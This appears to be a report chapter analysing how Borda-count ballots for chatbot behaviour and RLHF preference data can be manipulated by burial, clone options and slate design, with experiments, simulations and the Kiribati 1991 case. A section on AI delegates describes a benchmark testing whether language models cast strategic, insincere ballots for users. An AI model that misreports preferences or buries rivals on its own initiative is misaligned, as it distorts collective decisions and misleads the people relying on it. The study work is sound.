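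The 55 people who prefer B to V have a safe reply, but they have to coordinate. If they all ranked B first, R second and V last, B would have at least 110 points and V at most 90, whatever V's supporters did. The 15 of them who like R best would have to rank B above R. Green-Armytage reports that under the seven other rules in his study, a Condorcet winner can always be protected by some set of ballots that no group could gain by changing. Under the Borda count, there may be no such set.

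Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, tested a version of this trap at the University of Iowa. They divided students into groups of 14 and paid them according to which candidate won. In each group, four voters preferred Orange and then Green, four preferred Green and then Orange, and six preferred Blue. Orange's and Green's supporters earned $1.60 if their first choice won, $1.20 if their second choice won and $0.30 if Blue won. Everyone knew these payoffs and how many voters had each.

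If everyone ranked sincerely and Blue's supporters split their second places evenly, Orange and Green would have 15 points each and Blue 12. If one Orange supporter and one Green supporter buried each other's candidate, all three candidates would have 14 points. If two on each side did so, Blue would win. In the experiment, Orange's and Green's supporters buried each other's candidate on 19% of their ballots, or 14% when there was a poll before each election. Blue won about 10% of the elections without polls and 11% of those with them, counting ties as fractions of a win, and never won by more than one point.

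Voters avoided worse results by holding back from burial when Blue was a threat. They buried more often when it had trailed in the previous poll or election. But they voted eight times in the same group and saw the totals after each round, while people who answer a survey once get no such warning. Blue won 26% of the plurality elections without polls and 20% of those with them, so mutual burial did not make the Borda count worse than the rule it was meant to replace. The evidence for a difference between the rules was weak, because there were only six sessions in all.

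### How often the opportunity exists

The example has a close result by design. Green-Armytage's simulations show how common such opportunities are in general. They assume perfect information and coordination among the voters who would gain, so the rates measure opportunities and don't predict behaviour.

Besides random preferences, he used a model in which voters and candidates have positions on between 1 and 16 issues and voters favour the nearest candidate. He also used 21,474 survey responses, treating every possible group of three to six politicians from the same year as an election.

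Green-Armytage also tested burying and compromising separately. To bury, everyone who preferred a challenger to the winner moved the winner to the bottom of their ranking. To compromise, they moved the challenger to the top. They changed nothing else in either case. The table gives the share of four-candidate elections in which each strategy could succeed. The first figure is for 99 voters in a space with four issues, and the second is for the surveys. The Coombs rule repeatedly drops the candidate with the most last places.

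| Rule | Any insincere voting | Burying alone | Compromising alone | Strategic entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 7% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 4% / 4% | 0.4% |
| Two-round runoff | 11% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 4% | 0.4% |
| Minimax | 33% / 41% | 24% / 27% | 1% / 1% | 1.0% |
| Plurality | 43% / 51% | 0% / 0% | 42% / 51% | 3.0% |
| Coombs | 66% / 90% | 63% / 89% | 0% / 0% | 7.1% |
| Approval | 67% / 79% | 61% / 69% | 15% / 33% | not tested |
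| Borda | 70% / 78% | 46% / 43% | 22% / 40% | 13.9% |
| Rating scale | 72% / 81% | 64% / 68% | 21% / 41% | not tested |

Coombs, approval voting and rating scales are all more vulnerable to burial alone than the Borda count. Borda is still among the most vulnerable rules overall because it is also open to compromising, and voters can combine the two on one ballot. V's supporters in the example can't do this, since they already rank V first.

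With random preferences, 29 voters and four candidates, the Borda count was vulnerable to strategic voting in 98% of elections, 27% by burying alone and 73% by compromising alone. Most other voting rules were nearly as vulnerable. Random preferences tend to produce near-ties, so these results are a poor guide to a survey in which opinion leans clearly one way.

The number of candidates and the number of issues also matter when writing a ballot. In the survey data, the Borda count's overall rate rose from 55% with three candidates to 92% with six, while instant runoff's rose from 3% to 22%. In the simulated issue space with four candidates, the Borda rate was 90% with one issue and 65% with 16. A ballot whose options all lie along a single political axis may therefore be more exposed than one that raises several unrelated issues.

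For the last column, Green-Armytage assumed sincere voting in the issue space, started with two candidates and looked for an outsider who could get a better result by entering the race and losing. The figures are for 35 potential entrants. With only one potential entrant, the Borda rate was 1.5%, so most of the risk comes from having many people who could add an option. Under the Borda count, withdrawing a losing candidate helped in fewer than 3% of elections at every size tested, compared with up to 65% under plurality.

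A developer could try to find a topic on which people's preferences leave no room for manipulation. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi, identifies the sets of possible rankings in which every option is first in at least one ranking and no voter can ever gain by submitting a different ranking from the set, however ties are broken. Each such set consists of one ranking and its rotations, made by repeatedly moving the last option to the front. This allows 3 of the 6 possible rankings of three options, 4 of the 24 rankings of four, and 6 of the 720 rankings of six.

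Rotations work because everyone who prefers one option to another must place the two equally far apart, so no permitted ballot can widen the gap. In the example, the rankings of B's supporters (B, V, R) and R's supporters (R, B, V) are rotations of each other. The only other rotation is the burier's ballot (V, R, B), so V's supporters would fit the condition only if they sincerely preferred silence to an overview of the main views.

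The preferences in the example are single-peaked, which is the usual standard for well-behaved preferences. The options run from most to least opinionated, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With such preferences, a majority vote elects the middle voter's favourite, here B, and nobody gains by lying. Barbie and colleagues point out that the sets of rankings on which the Borda count is safe from lying are the ones that produce majority cycles. A developer can't expect real opinions to fit one of those sets, and a public ballot normally lets people submit any ranking they like.

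### Whether voters take the opportunity

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran what they believed to be the first laboratory test of strategic voting under the Borda count. At the University of Bonn, 144 people voted in committees of three on four options, a, b, c and d. One member of each committee knew the other two members' preferences, while the others knew only their own. If all three voted sincerely, b would win with 10 points, ahead of a with 9, c with 8 and d with 3. The informed voter's real order was a, b, c, d. Submitting a, d, c, b would cut b to 8 points and elect a, earning that voter an extra €1.50.

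When all three voted at the same time, only 11% of informed voters in one version and 17% in another submitted a ballot that would have elected option a. In two further versions, the informed voter also saw the other two ballots before voting. Of those who could elect option a, 50% and 52% did so. Changing the payoffs so that a different option gave everyone an equal amount made no significant difference, which suggests that concern for fairness was not what stopped people from voting this way.

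Uncertainty is a better explanation. After a successful burial, option a would lead b and c by only one point, so a single unexpected ballot could elect c and cost the burier at least €1.80. Nearly half of the informed voters who couldn't see the other ballots instead moved b, their second choice and the likely winner, up to first place. These insincere ballots helped the option that a burier would have tried to defeat. Several of the voters said they wanted to avoid a worse result.

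People without useful information also misreported their preferences. About a quarter of the uninformed voters' ballots were insincere, as were 27% of the ballots from the same two roles in a later control experiment, in which none of the 96 participants knew anyone else's preferences. Kube and Puppe suggest that people who turn up for an experiment feel they ought to do more than state their preferences. A developer should expect some insincere rankings even from a panel with nothing to gain, although these need not favour any particular side.

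People misreport their preferences a good deal under the Borda count, but often do it badly. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. Voters were least sincere under the Borda count, but also least likely to choose the ballot that would serve them best, while plurality voters were both the most sincere and the most sophisticated. This result is less at odds with Kube and Puppe's experiment than it first appears, because only 31% of their informed voters were sincere.

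*Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* likewise concludes, from separate experiments that did not test Borda, that people vote strategically only when the calculation isn't too demanding. This limits what voters will do on their own, but a campaign organiser can do the calculation once and tell everyone to put B last.

Ordinary voters also seem to use the Borda count well. *Voting for Compromises* reports three experiments with 5,820 participants in electorates of different sizes. The Borda count and approval voting favoured fair and efficient options and avoided extreme ones, while plurality could lead to the widespread selection of selfish options. The experiments suggest that a Borda count among strangers is fairly safe from deliberate burial, provided they can't see one another's ballots.

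### Whether insincere voting does any harm

Lehtinen's argument that strategic voting can improve the result depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone in the example gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite and 0 from their last choice. If everyone values their second choice at 0.5, B's total benefit is 70 and V's is 65, so burial would replace the better option with a worse one. If V's supporters value B at only 0.1, B's total falls to 52 and burial elects the better option. The totals are equal when V's supporters value B at about 0.39.

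In Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voters may bury rivals, and those who value their second choice highly may also move it up to first place. An option with strong support therefore tends to gain more from insincere ballots than it loses. Lehtinen considers a setting with about 10 to 12% strategic voters the most realistic, and the results there are still better than under sincere voting.

The case is weaker for burial alone. When Lehtinen let voters bury a rival but not promote their second choice, insincere voting helped only if voters' strength of feeling was closely tied to which ranking they held. Promoting a second choice helped with or without that link. Whether strategic voting helps also depends on the standard, because it made the Condorcet winner less likely to win in these simulations, as burial does in the example. Lehtinen replies that the Condorcet standard ignores strength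 of feeling, so it is a poor way to judge voters who act on how strongly they feel.

The model's assumptions about who votes strategically are harder to apply to a public survey. Every voter in the model could vote strategically, except in some runs where one of the six types of voter always ranked sincerely. That exception made little difference to the results, but even those runs were very different from an open poll in which one side has a campaign and everybody else answers honestly. The model also made every possible ranking equally likely, so it had no large opposed blocs.

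### Strategic annotators and AI delegates

Annotators whose choices train a reward model can also misreport, and they may be easier to organise than the public because they work for the same contractor. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who want different things and care about how the trained system behaves, and proved that one dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method designed for people with different preferences. In their example, the annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains influence over everything else.

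This result is a worst case for a different method and doesn't transfer directly to a Borda count. With m options, one person who changes a sincere ballot can improve a preferred challenger's score relative to the leader's by at most m − 2 points. The result is more worrying for systems that count each annotator's estimated strength of preference in full.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the average benefit that the best policy would bring. They did this by turning the training method into a voting rule and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, the rule must either let one annotator dictate the result or choose between two fixed outcomes, and both kinds of rule can ignore what most people want.

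One proposed compromise is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. Someone whose value is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. Under additional assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator provides more data, and the policy approaches the best one as both the number of annotators and the amount of data grow. To use this method, a developer has to record who made each choice. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to one pool of anonymous comparisons discards that information.

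AI delegates that rank options for their users remove the difficulty of working out a strategic ballot, which holds back human voters. A ballot with four options has only 24 possible rankings, so a simple program that knows the other ballots can try them all. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this kind of search. It gives a language model a preference order, the other voters' ballots and one of five voting rules, including the Borda count, and asks it for a ballot. An exact search then shows whether a false ranking could have produced a better result under that preference order, and whether the model found one.

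The benchmark has 600 elections and four styles of prompt, which ask the model to vote sincerely, strategically, as a good citizen or as an expert. It counts failed attempts at manipulation separately from successful ones, and records when models misreport with nothing to gain. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues publish the test and its baselines but no results for language models, so it doesn't yet show how often these models manipulate. In an earlier study they cite, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit studied more than 100,000 small neural networks and found that the Borda count was comparatively easy to learn to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively hard.

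Current models could certainly do the arithmetic, but a developer needs to find out whether a delegate would bury a rival when its user has simply asked for the best result. The benchmark is useful for this because it can be run with different prompts, including the instructions that real delegates would receive. If thousands of people use the same delegate, one line in its instructions could affect the ranking as much as an organised campaign would, even if no user decided to lie.

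### Questions to ask about an exercise

**Who knows the tally?** Members of a paid panel usually see only their own questions, and the developer can withhold all results until voting closes. Voters in Kube and Puppe's experiment seldom manipulated when they couldn't see the other ballots. An open poll with a running total removes this protection, as does a repeated survey that publishes each round's results before the next. A preliminary poll is no better, because people can misreport in that too. Under the Borda count in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment, only 32% of the poll responses from Orange's and Green's supporters were sincere, compared with 76% of their election ballots. Secrecy may not be enough, though, because V's supporters need to know only that B is the main rival, and they might guess that from the question.

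If V's supporters each decided independently whether to bury B, and did so at the rates Forsythe and colleagues observed, 6 to 9 of them would bury B, short of the 11 they need. Similar behaviour by B's supporters would cancel most of the effect. An advocacy group with a mailing list could coordinate enough others to reach 11 in an open poll, but would find this much harder in a panel whose members the developer randomly selects and randomly assigns to questions.

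A fake respondent shifts the result more than a real participant who buries a rival, because the fake adds a whole ballot. Each fake ballot ranking V first, R second and B last gives V two points and B none, so six of them would overturn B's lead of 10. Checking identities therefore matters even if every real participant is honest. For AI delegates, the equivalent check is whether one person or company controls many of them.

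The developer should check how many ballots decide each question, because the total number of participants can be misleading. If 1,000 people each answer one of 60 questions, each question gets about 17 ballots, and one or two buriers can decide a close result. Random assignment also helps, since a group that makes up 5% of the participants would average less than one member per panel of 17. If people can choose their questions, the whole group can answer the same one. For each result, the developer should calculate g/d and compare it with the number of people who ranked the challenger above the leader.

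People have more reason to bury a rival when they care about the result and their ranking could decide it. Paid panellists receive the same fee whichever option wins, and if staff will review the result anyway, burying a rival may achieve nothing. A binding vote on how a chatbot discusses abortion or immigration would attract groups that already spend heavily to influence opinion. Kube and Puppe treat their manipulation rate of about one half as an upper limit, arguing that real elections are more complicated and voters less experienced. That limit is reasonable for strangers with €1.50 at stake, but not for members of an organised campaign who know which option to put last.

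## Choosing which behaviours go on the ballot

Burial requires voters to misreport their preferences, but adding the clone V2 to the slate (the set of options put to the vote) changed the winner even though the ballots were sincere. A new option affects a Borda count in a simple way, so a developer can work out in advance which additions can change the winner.

### What a new option does to a lead

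When a new option x joins the slate, A gains a point from every voter who prefers A to x, and B gains a point from every voter who prefers B to x. Nothing else about their totals changes, so

change in A's lead over B = (voters who prefer A to x) − (voters who prefer B to x).

In the clone example, all 100 people prefer V to V2, and 55 prefer B to V2. Adding V2 therefore gives V a net gain of 100 − 55 = 45 points over B, which turns a 10-point deficit into a 35-point lead. This matches the earlier totals of 230 and 195.

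Only voters who place x between A and B affect the lead, because a voter who ranks x below both gives each of them a point and a voter who ranks x above both gives neither a point. In the clone example, V's 45 supporters are the ones who place x in between. Nobody would place a second wording of the refusal between B and V, so adding one would leave B's lead at 10 points.

A clone of V helps V only if people broadly agree on which wording is better. If they split evenly, 50 prefer V to V2 and 55 prefer B to V2, so V falls another 5 points behind B. If at least 66 of the 100 prefer one wording to the other, the preferred wording wins. If the split is closer than 65 to 35, B stays ahead.

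| Slate, with sincere ballots | V's lead over B | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| V, B, R | −10 | B |
| Add V2, which everyone ranks just below V | +35 | V |
| Add V2, with people evenly split between V and V2 | −15 | B |
| Add B2, which everyone ranks just below B | −65 | B |
| Add both V2 and B2, each just below its original | −20 | B |
| Add a second wording of R | −10 | B |

An option can land between the front-runners without being a trick. Suppose the ballot adds a hybrid, H, in which the chatbot lays out the main views and then gives its own. V's supporters might rank the options V, H, B, R, B's supporters B, H, V, R, and R's supporters R, B, H, V. The 45 people who prefer V to B and the 55 who prefer B to V all place H between the two, so B's lead grows from 10 points to 20. A compromise that both sides place in the middle increases the lead of the front-runner the majority prefers, whereas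 only one side places V2 between V and B.

### Filler makes burial easier

Options that everyone ranks last don't change the lead between B and V on sincere ballots, because all voters prefer both B and V to them, but they do matter once somebody starts burying.

Suppose the slate gains two such options, F1 and F2, perhaps a reply in verse and a bare link to an encyclopaedia. The sincere totals become 340 for B, 330 for V and 230 for R. One of V's supporters, whose real order is V, B, R, F1, F2, can now submit V, R, F1, F2, B, which moves B down three places instead of one. Four such ballots take 12 points from B, and V wins by 330 to 328. Without the filler, V's side needed 11 buriers. With ten filler options, a single burier could move B down eleven places and make V the winner.

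Filler also makes mutual burial more dangerous. With three options, R overtook B only when about 85% of each side was burying. With F1 and F2 on the ballot, it does so at about 50%. If 23 of V's supporters and 20 of B's put the rival favourite last and keep everything else in order, R wins with 273 points to B's 271 and V's 270.

Voters who dislike R might instead rank the filler second and third, voting V, F1, F2, R, B or B, F1, F2, R, V. If all 85 supporters of V and B did so, F1 would win with 270 points to V's 210, even though all 100 voters actually prefer each of the three real answers to F1.

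Survey designers sometimes include an obviously bad answer to catch participants who aren't paying attention. In a Borda count, this check belongs in a separate question.

### Independence of clones

When Tideman was 12, he stood for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Adding or withdrawing a losing option to change the winner is called strategic nomination. Tideman's nomination would have failed under the Borda count. If Michelle's and Charlotte's voters had each put the other girl second, Michelle would have had at least 35 points to his 26. Under that rule, a candidate can improve his chances by nominating a slightly less popular friend of his own.

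Tideman's independence of clones criterion rules out both tricks. He calls a group of two or more options clones if the group leaves out at least one option on the ballot and no voter ranks an outside option between any two members or level with one of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a clone wins or, if none does, which outside option wins.

The Borda count can also fail when neither clone is a serious contender. In one of Tideman's examples, 48 voters rank five options, and y beats x by 9 points. Option w, a clone of v, finishes last, with v just above it. Without w on the ballot, x beats y by 7 points. The result reverses because 31 voters prefer y to w and only 15 prefer x to w, so including w shifts the margin by 16 points in y's favour. Copying a losing option gives extra weight to the contests against it, which helps whichever front-runner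 does better in those contests.

Instant-runoff voting meets the criterion, and so does ranked pairs, a rule Tideman designed. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that contradict those already accepted. The original version could fail the criterion in a small set of cases, which Zavist and Tideman (1989) removed with a special tie-break in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*. In the example with 100 voters, ranked pairs elects B with or without V2. A developer who keeps the Borda count has to get this protection from how the slate is built.

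### Winning by nominating more candidates

If anyone may add options, both sides have a reason to keep adding them. In *The Borda voting system is fatally defective*, the economist Quiggin imagines an electorate of 60 Red and 40 Blue voters. With one candidate each, R1 and B1, Red wins. The Blues then nominate a second candidate, B2, whom everyone likes slightly less than B1. Blue voters rank B1, B2, R1 and Red voters rank R1, B1, B2. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, B1 gets 240 points, R1 gets 220 and B2 gets 140, so the minority wins even though everyone voted sincerely.

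By the formula, each additional candidate of this kind gives the minority's favourite one more point over the rival per minority voter. One such candidate is enough to overturn any majority smaller than two thirds, and nine would overturn a majority of 90%.

The Reds can defend themselves by splitting their second places between the two Blue candidates. If the Blues respond by secretly agreeing, at random, which of their two to put first, R1 still wins by 220 to 210. But with 54 Reds and 46 Blues, the Blues win even against this defence, and the same arithmetic shows that it fails whenever the majority is below about 57%. It would therefore fail in the chatbot example, where V would still beat B by at least 7 points if the 55 people who prefer B to V split their second places as evenly as possible between V and V2.

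The Reds can respond more reliably by nominating a second candidate of their own, but the Blues can then nominate a third, and so on. Quiggin concludes that the rule works only if there are limits on who may stand, and that setting those limits then amounts to a first round of voting. Green-Armytage's simulations support this view, since strategic entry became far more common in them as the pool of potential entrants grew.

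#### Kiribati, 1991

The parliament of Kiribati, a Pacific island republic, used a Borda count to choose the candidates for president. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) describes how each member ranked four of the people proposed, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the top four went on to a national election. In 1991, when the first president had served the maximum three terms, four political groups each proposed two people. When the count began, it became clear that the government and a group of independents called Waaki ae Boou had agreed to exchange preferences.

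| Candidate | Proposed by | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teatao Teannaki** | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| **Roniti Teiwaki** | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| **Boanareke Boanareke** | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| **Beniamina Tinga** | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
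| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The four candidates in bold went on the ballot. Tito and Tentoa, the leaders of the other two groups, were among the most popular politicians in the country, and many voters were surprised that they weren't on it. Boanareke and Tinga had no first places. According to Reilly, who draws on an analysis by Howard Van Trease, they were "dummy" candidates who went home to their islands and didn't campaign. Together they got less than 10% of the national vote, and Teannaki became president.

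Only the leaders of the four groups received any first places. Boanareke and Tinga got through by collecting 25 of the 41 second places and 26 of the 41 third places. The two allied groups combined extra candidates with burial. Members could give their middle preferences to the running mates instead of a popular rival, and they mostly ranked even the leader of the allied group fourth.

The case differs from Quiggin's example because the alliance was a majority. Its two leaders together received 28 of the 41 first-place votes, and a disciplined majority can dominate many procedures for filling several seats. But without the running mates, the alliance would have had only two candidates, and at least two of the four places would have gone to other groups.

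Reilly considers such manipulation a real danger in small committees but a remote one in mass elections, where voters would need a great deal of information and coordination. His other case is Nauru, which elects its parliament with a variant that gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. He found no evidence of damaging strategic voting there, but little evidence of its absence either. In a public survey about chatbots, a few people usually write the slate even if thousands vote, so a large panel offers more protection against burial than against added options.

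### When a model writes the slate

Developers usually have a language model write the candidate responses, which can fill a slate with clones even if nobody intends to affect the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, each worded in many ways. Some responses paraphrase others, reorder the points or run a little longer. The number of versions of an answer then depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as well as on what people want. Software can find exact copies easily, but near-copies are harder to detect and become more common as models get better at paraphrasing.

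Suppose a developer samples six responses to the political question from a model that usually lays out the main views. The slate might contain four versions of B, one of V and one of R. If everyone agrees on which version of B is best, that version leads V by 175 points instead of 10. If people can't tell the versions apart, each still leads V by 25. If the model usually gave its own opinion, the slate could instead contain four versions of V. The best of them would then beat B by 125 points if everyone agreed on which was best. The model's habits and the developer's choice of prompt and sampling method therefore determine which options are on the ballot, as a party does when it nominates candidates.

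Hitzig and colleagues describe how OpenAI's collective alignment study built its slates. A model generated different points of view on the ideal answer to each prompt, then wrote responses simulating those views. The researchers picked four responses per prompt at random. Asking for different viewpoints should produce more variety than sampling the same prompt repeatedly, but a random draw doesn't guarantee that the four chosen responses differ.

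If four responses to the political question are drawn at random from a pool of 12, with four each of types B, V and R, at least one type must repeat. About 42% of draws would miss at least one type, and 14% would miss B. About 19% would contain two versions of V and one each of B and R, which is the slate on which V can beat B. These chance differences could decide the result on a particular prompt, even if they favoured no viewpoint across hundreds of prompts. That would matter if another developer used the same sampling method for a binding vote.

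A safer method is to draw one behaviour at random from each type. The developer then has to define the types.

### Closing the slate

The simplest remedy is to settle the list of options before voting starts and publish the rules for getting onto it. For the chatbot question, the developer could first list differences in behaviour, such as whether the chatbot gives an opinion, lays out other people's or declines to answer. Each combination worth considering would get one option, and a model or a person would then write the wording. If the developer also published every option it considered, with a reason for each exclusion, outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rules.

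This stops an advocacy group from adding a sixth version of its favourite answer, but it leaves the developer in control of what Quiggin regards as the first round. A company that would rather its chatbot avoided politics could pad the slate or leave out a popular alternative. Anyone who reads the ballot can see padding, but an omission is harder to notice because people can't rank an answer they weren't offered. One remedy is to let groups with opposing views propose options, giving each the same number of places. In the table of slates above, adding one clone for each side leaves B ahead. But the developer has to identify the sides in advance, and a group it doesn't recognise gets no places.

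A small pilot can show which options to review. The developer asks some people to rank the draft slate and identifies the two leading options. For each remaining option, it counts how many people prefer one leader to that option and subtracts how many prefer the other leader to it. If the difference is larger than the gap between the leaders' Borda scores, the option may be deciding the result. It could still be a legitimate option, so the developer should read it before removing it.

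### Merging duplicates

A developer can also merge similar options, as Hitzig and colleagues did with CoVal, the dataset of criteria for judging responses. The full version averages 15.4 criteria per prompt. To make the shorter version, they used a language model and human review to rewrite the criteria, merge those with the same meaning and adjust their scores. They then kept up to four per prompt that had high ratings and didn't conflict.

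For the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, three participants' requests for real-world examples and statistics correspond to one merged criterion about citing pilots and studies, and little seems lost in the merging. But another criterion in the full version is neutrality "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way. The nearest criterion in the short version is giving thorough pros and cons so that users can reach their own conclusion, with no exception for strong evidence. Whether these two criteria express the same idea is a substantive question about how a chatbot should behave, and people who disagree about V and B might well disagree about it.

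Adjacent rankings are a reason to compare the texts of two options, but someone has to decide whether they describe the same behaviour. In the original example, B and V are adjacent on all 100 ballots because R is always either first or last. By Tideman's definition they are clones, although one means giving an opinion and the other means withholding it. The hybrid H would be a clone of both. Automatically merging options that voters ranked together would therefore erase the disagreement that the survey was meant to resolve.

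Merging is most useful for obvious duplicates like V and V2. If the developer removes V2 from the complete rankings and counts again, B wins as before. The developer should write down the test for a duplicate before seeing any ballots, because afterwards it would know which result each merger produces.

### Weighting options by distinctness

Large collections of model responses may contain thousands of texts that differ only by small degrees, so it is unclear which ones to merge. Instead of merging responses, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving each one a weight that shrinks as more responses are similar to it. Their proposal is meant for reward models, which can be sensitive to clones, as the Borda count is.

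They treat each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. In practice, the coordinates come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every slate and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives those two responses scores within δ of each other and changes no existing response's score by more than δ. The condition applies when the observed win rates match the true rates in the population. It is stricter than Tideman's criterion in one respect, because it requires all the scores to stay nearly the same, rather than only requiring the same winner.

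The standard method fails this test even with exact copies. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population of three groups (40%, 30% and 30%) who disagree about responses a, b and c. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the Borda scores are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c raises a's score to 2.04 and b's to 2.14, so b takes the lead. As in Tideman's example with 48 voters, the second c adds more to b's score because people prefer b to c 64% of the time and a to c only 45% of the time.

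#### How the weights work

A response's weight is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the slate. Procaccia and colleagues use the example of a square with sides of length 1 and three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy about 0.395. The weights of the other two responses fall to about 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy now make up half the slate, but their combined weight is only 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone.

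When the method fits the scores, it multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both responses. It then ranks responses by a weighted win rate, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. If the responses are spread evenly through the space, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same result as the standard one. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that how much each person likes a response changes only gradually as the text changes.

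#### The "Describe Paris" experiment

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
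| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The first dataset had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on topics drawn at random from those three. The second had the same size and annotators, but the draw included a fourth topic, restaurants, which is close to a clone of food. The researchers then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the texts and averaged the results over 20 runs.

With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second, although nobody had become more interested in art. The formula for added options predicts this change. If annotators followed their types exactly, 70% would prefer art to restaurants and 40% would prefer romance to restaurants. For every 100 annotators, art would gain 30 points on romance, enough to turn a 10-point deficit into a 20-point lead.

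With the weighted method, the average scores of the three topics were roughly the same in both datasets. To estimate the weights, the researchers had to define the space of all possible responses, and they first used a cube in the space of embeddings. Much of that cube may not correspond to any sensible description of Paris, so they also tried a region closer to the actual texts. With that region, romance came first both with and without the clones.

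The experiment shows that clones can change what a reward model favours, but not how often this happens. Procaccia and colleagues chose circular preferences, with romance beating art, art beating food and food beating romance, and they don't expect ordinary answers to "describe Paris" to divide so sharply by topic. The annotators were simulated. The theorem also assumes that each pair of responses is compared many times, but in the experiment each newly written response appeared in only one comparison, as often happens in practice. Procaccia and colleagues suggest that clustering similar responses first and treating each cluster as one option could help, but someone would again have to decide where to draw the boundaries.

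#### Why the weights don't rescue B

The 100 ballots show a further limit of the weighted method. Suppose B and R each have a weight of one third, while V and V2 share the remaining third equally. If a behaviour's comparison with itself again counts as half a win, B's weighted win rate is 63.3% and V's is 68.3%, so V still wins. V2 counts for less than before, but V beats it on every ballot, and those wins are enough to overturn B's narrow lead even though V2 has only half the weight of B or R.

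This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Procaccia and colleagues assume that annotators choose with some randomness, so that two almost identical responses each win about half the time. If that were true of V and V2, V's weighted win rate would be 60%, the same as without the clone, and B would win. But a complete ranking records even the slightest preference as a full step, so the effect is large when 100 people share the same slight preference. On these ballots, B would win only if V2 had less than a fifth of the weight that it shares with V. In a survey that collects rankings, treating close variants as tied or removing all but one is safer.

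### A measure over possible options

The same difficulty arises when moral theories take the place of voters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that a person unsure which moral theory is correct should use the Borda count when some of the theories only rank actions, without showing how much better one is than another. They acknowledge that the result depends on how one divides up the options. "Give to charity" can be one option, or several that differ only in the method of payment. They also note that the Borda count violates contraction consistency, which roughly requires that removing options a person wouldn't choose leaves the choice unchanged.

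In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains a solution from his thesis that uses a measure, a way of assigning sizes to parts of a space. Drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with one's left hand at 3 p.m. tomorrow. An option's score depends on the total size of the options it beats, not on how many there are. Splitting an option into ten variants also splits its size among them, so a rival that beats all ten gets no more credit than before.

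The idea is close to the weighting by Procaccia and colleagues and has the same weakness on the 100 ballots. If V and V2 are equally large, V gets credit for beating its own variant and wins. If V2 is a narrow special case, like drinking tea with the left hand, it has little weight and B wins. The result depends on whether answers with a sentence of apology make up half of "giving an opinion" or a small part of it, and the ballots don't contain that information.

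Embeddings measure how similar two replies are, but choosing an embedding also means deciding which similarities matter. Two replies may share nearly all their words and still differ in whether the chatbot takes a side, while two others may both be refusals and share hardly any words. Halpern and colleagues observe that with weighting, the designer has to specify when responses count as close rather than find duplicates. To help decide this, a developer could show pairs of responses to people who aren't voting and ask whether a chatbot that switched from one to the other would be following a different rule. If they disagreed about a pair, the developer would still have to choose, and should publish the choice before the vote.

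## Letting people rank only some of the options

Even a carefully built slate may be too long to rank. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, repeat the common belief that a voter can rank at most five to nine options. This is a rule of thumb from a 1956 psychology paper on how much information people can hold in mind, not a finding about ballots. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, mention a mayoral election with as many as 66 candidates. They doubt that voters can rank more than about eight without ordering the lowest ones arbitrarily.

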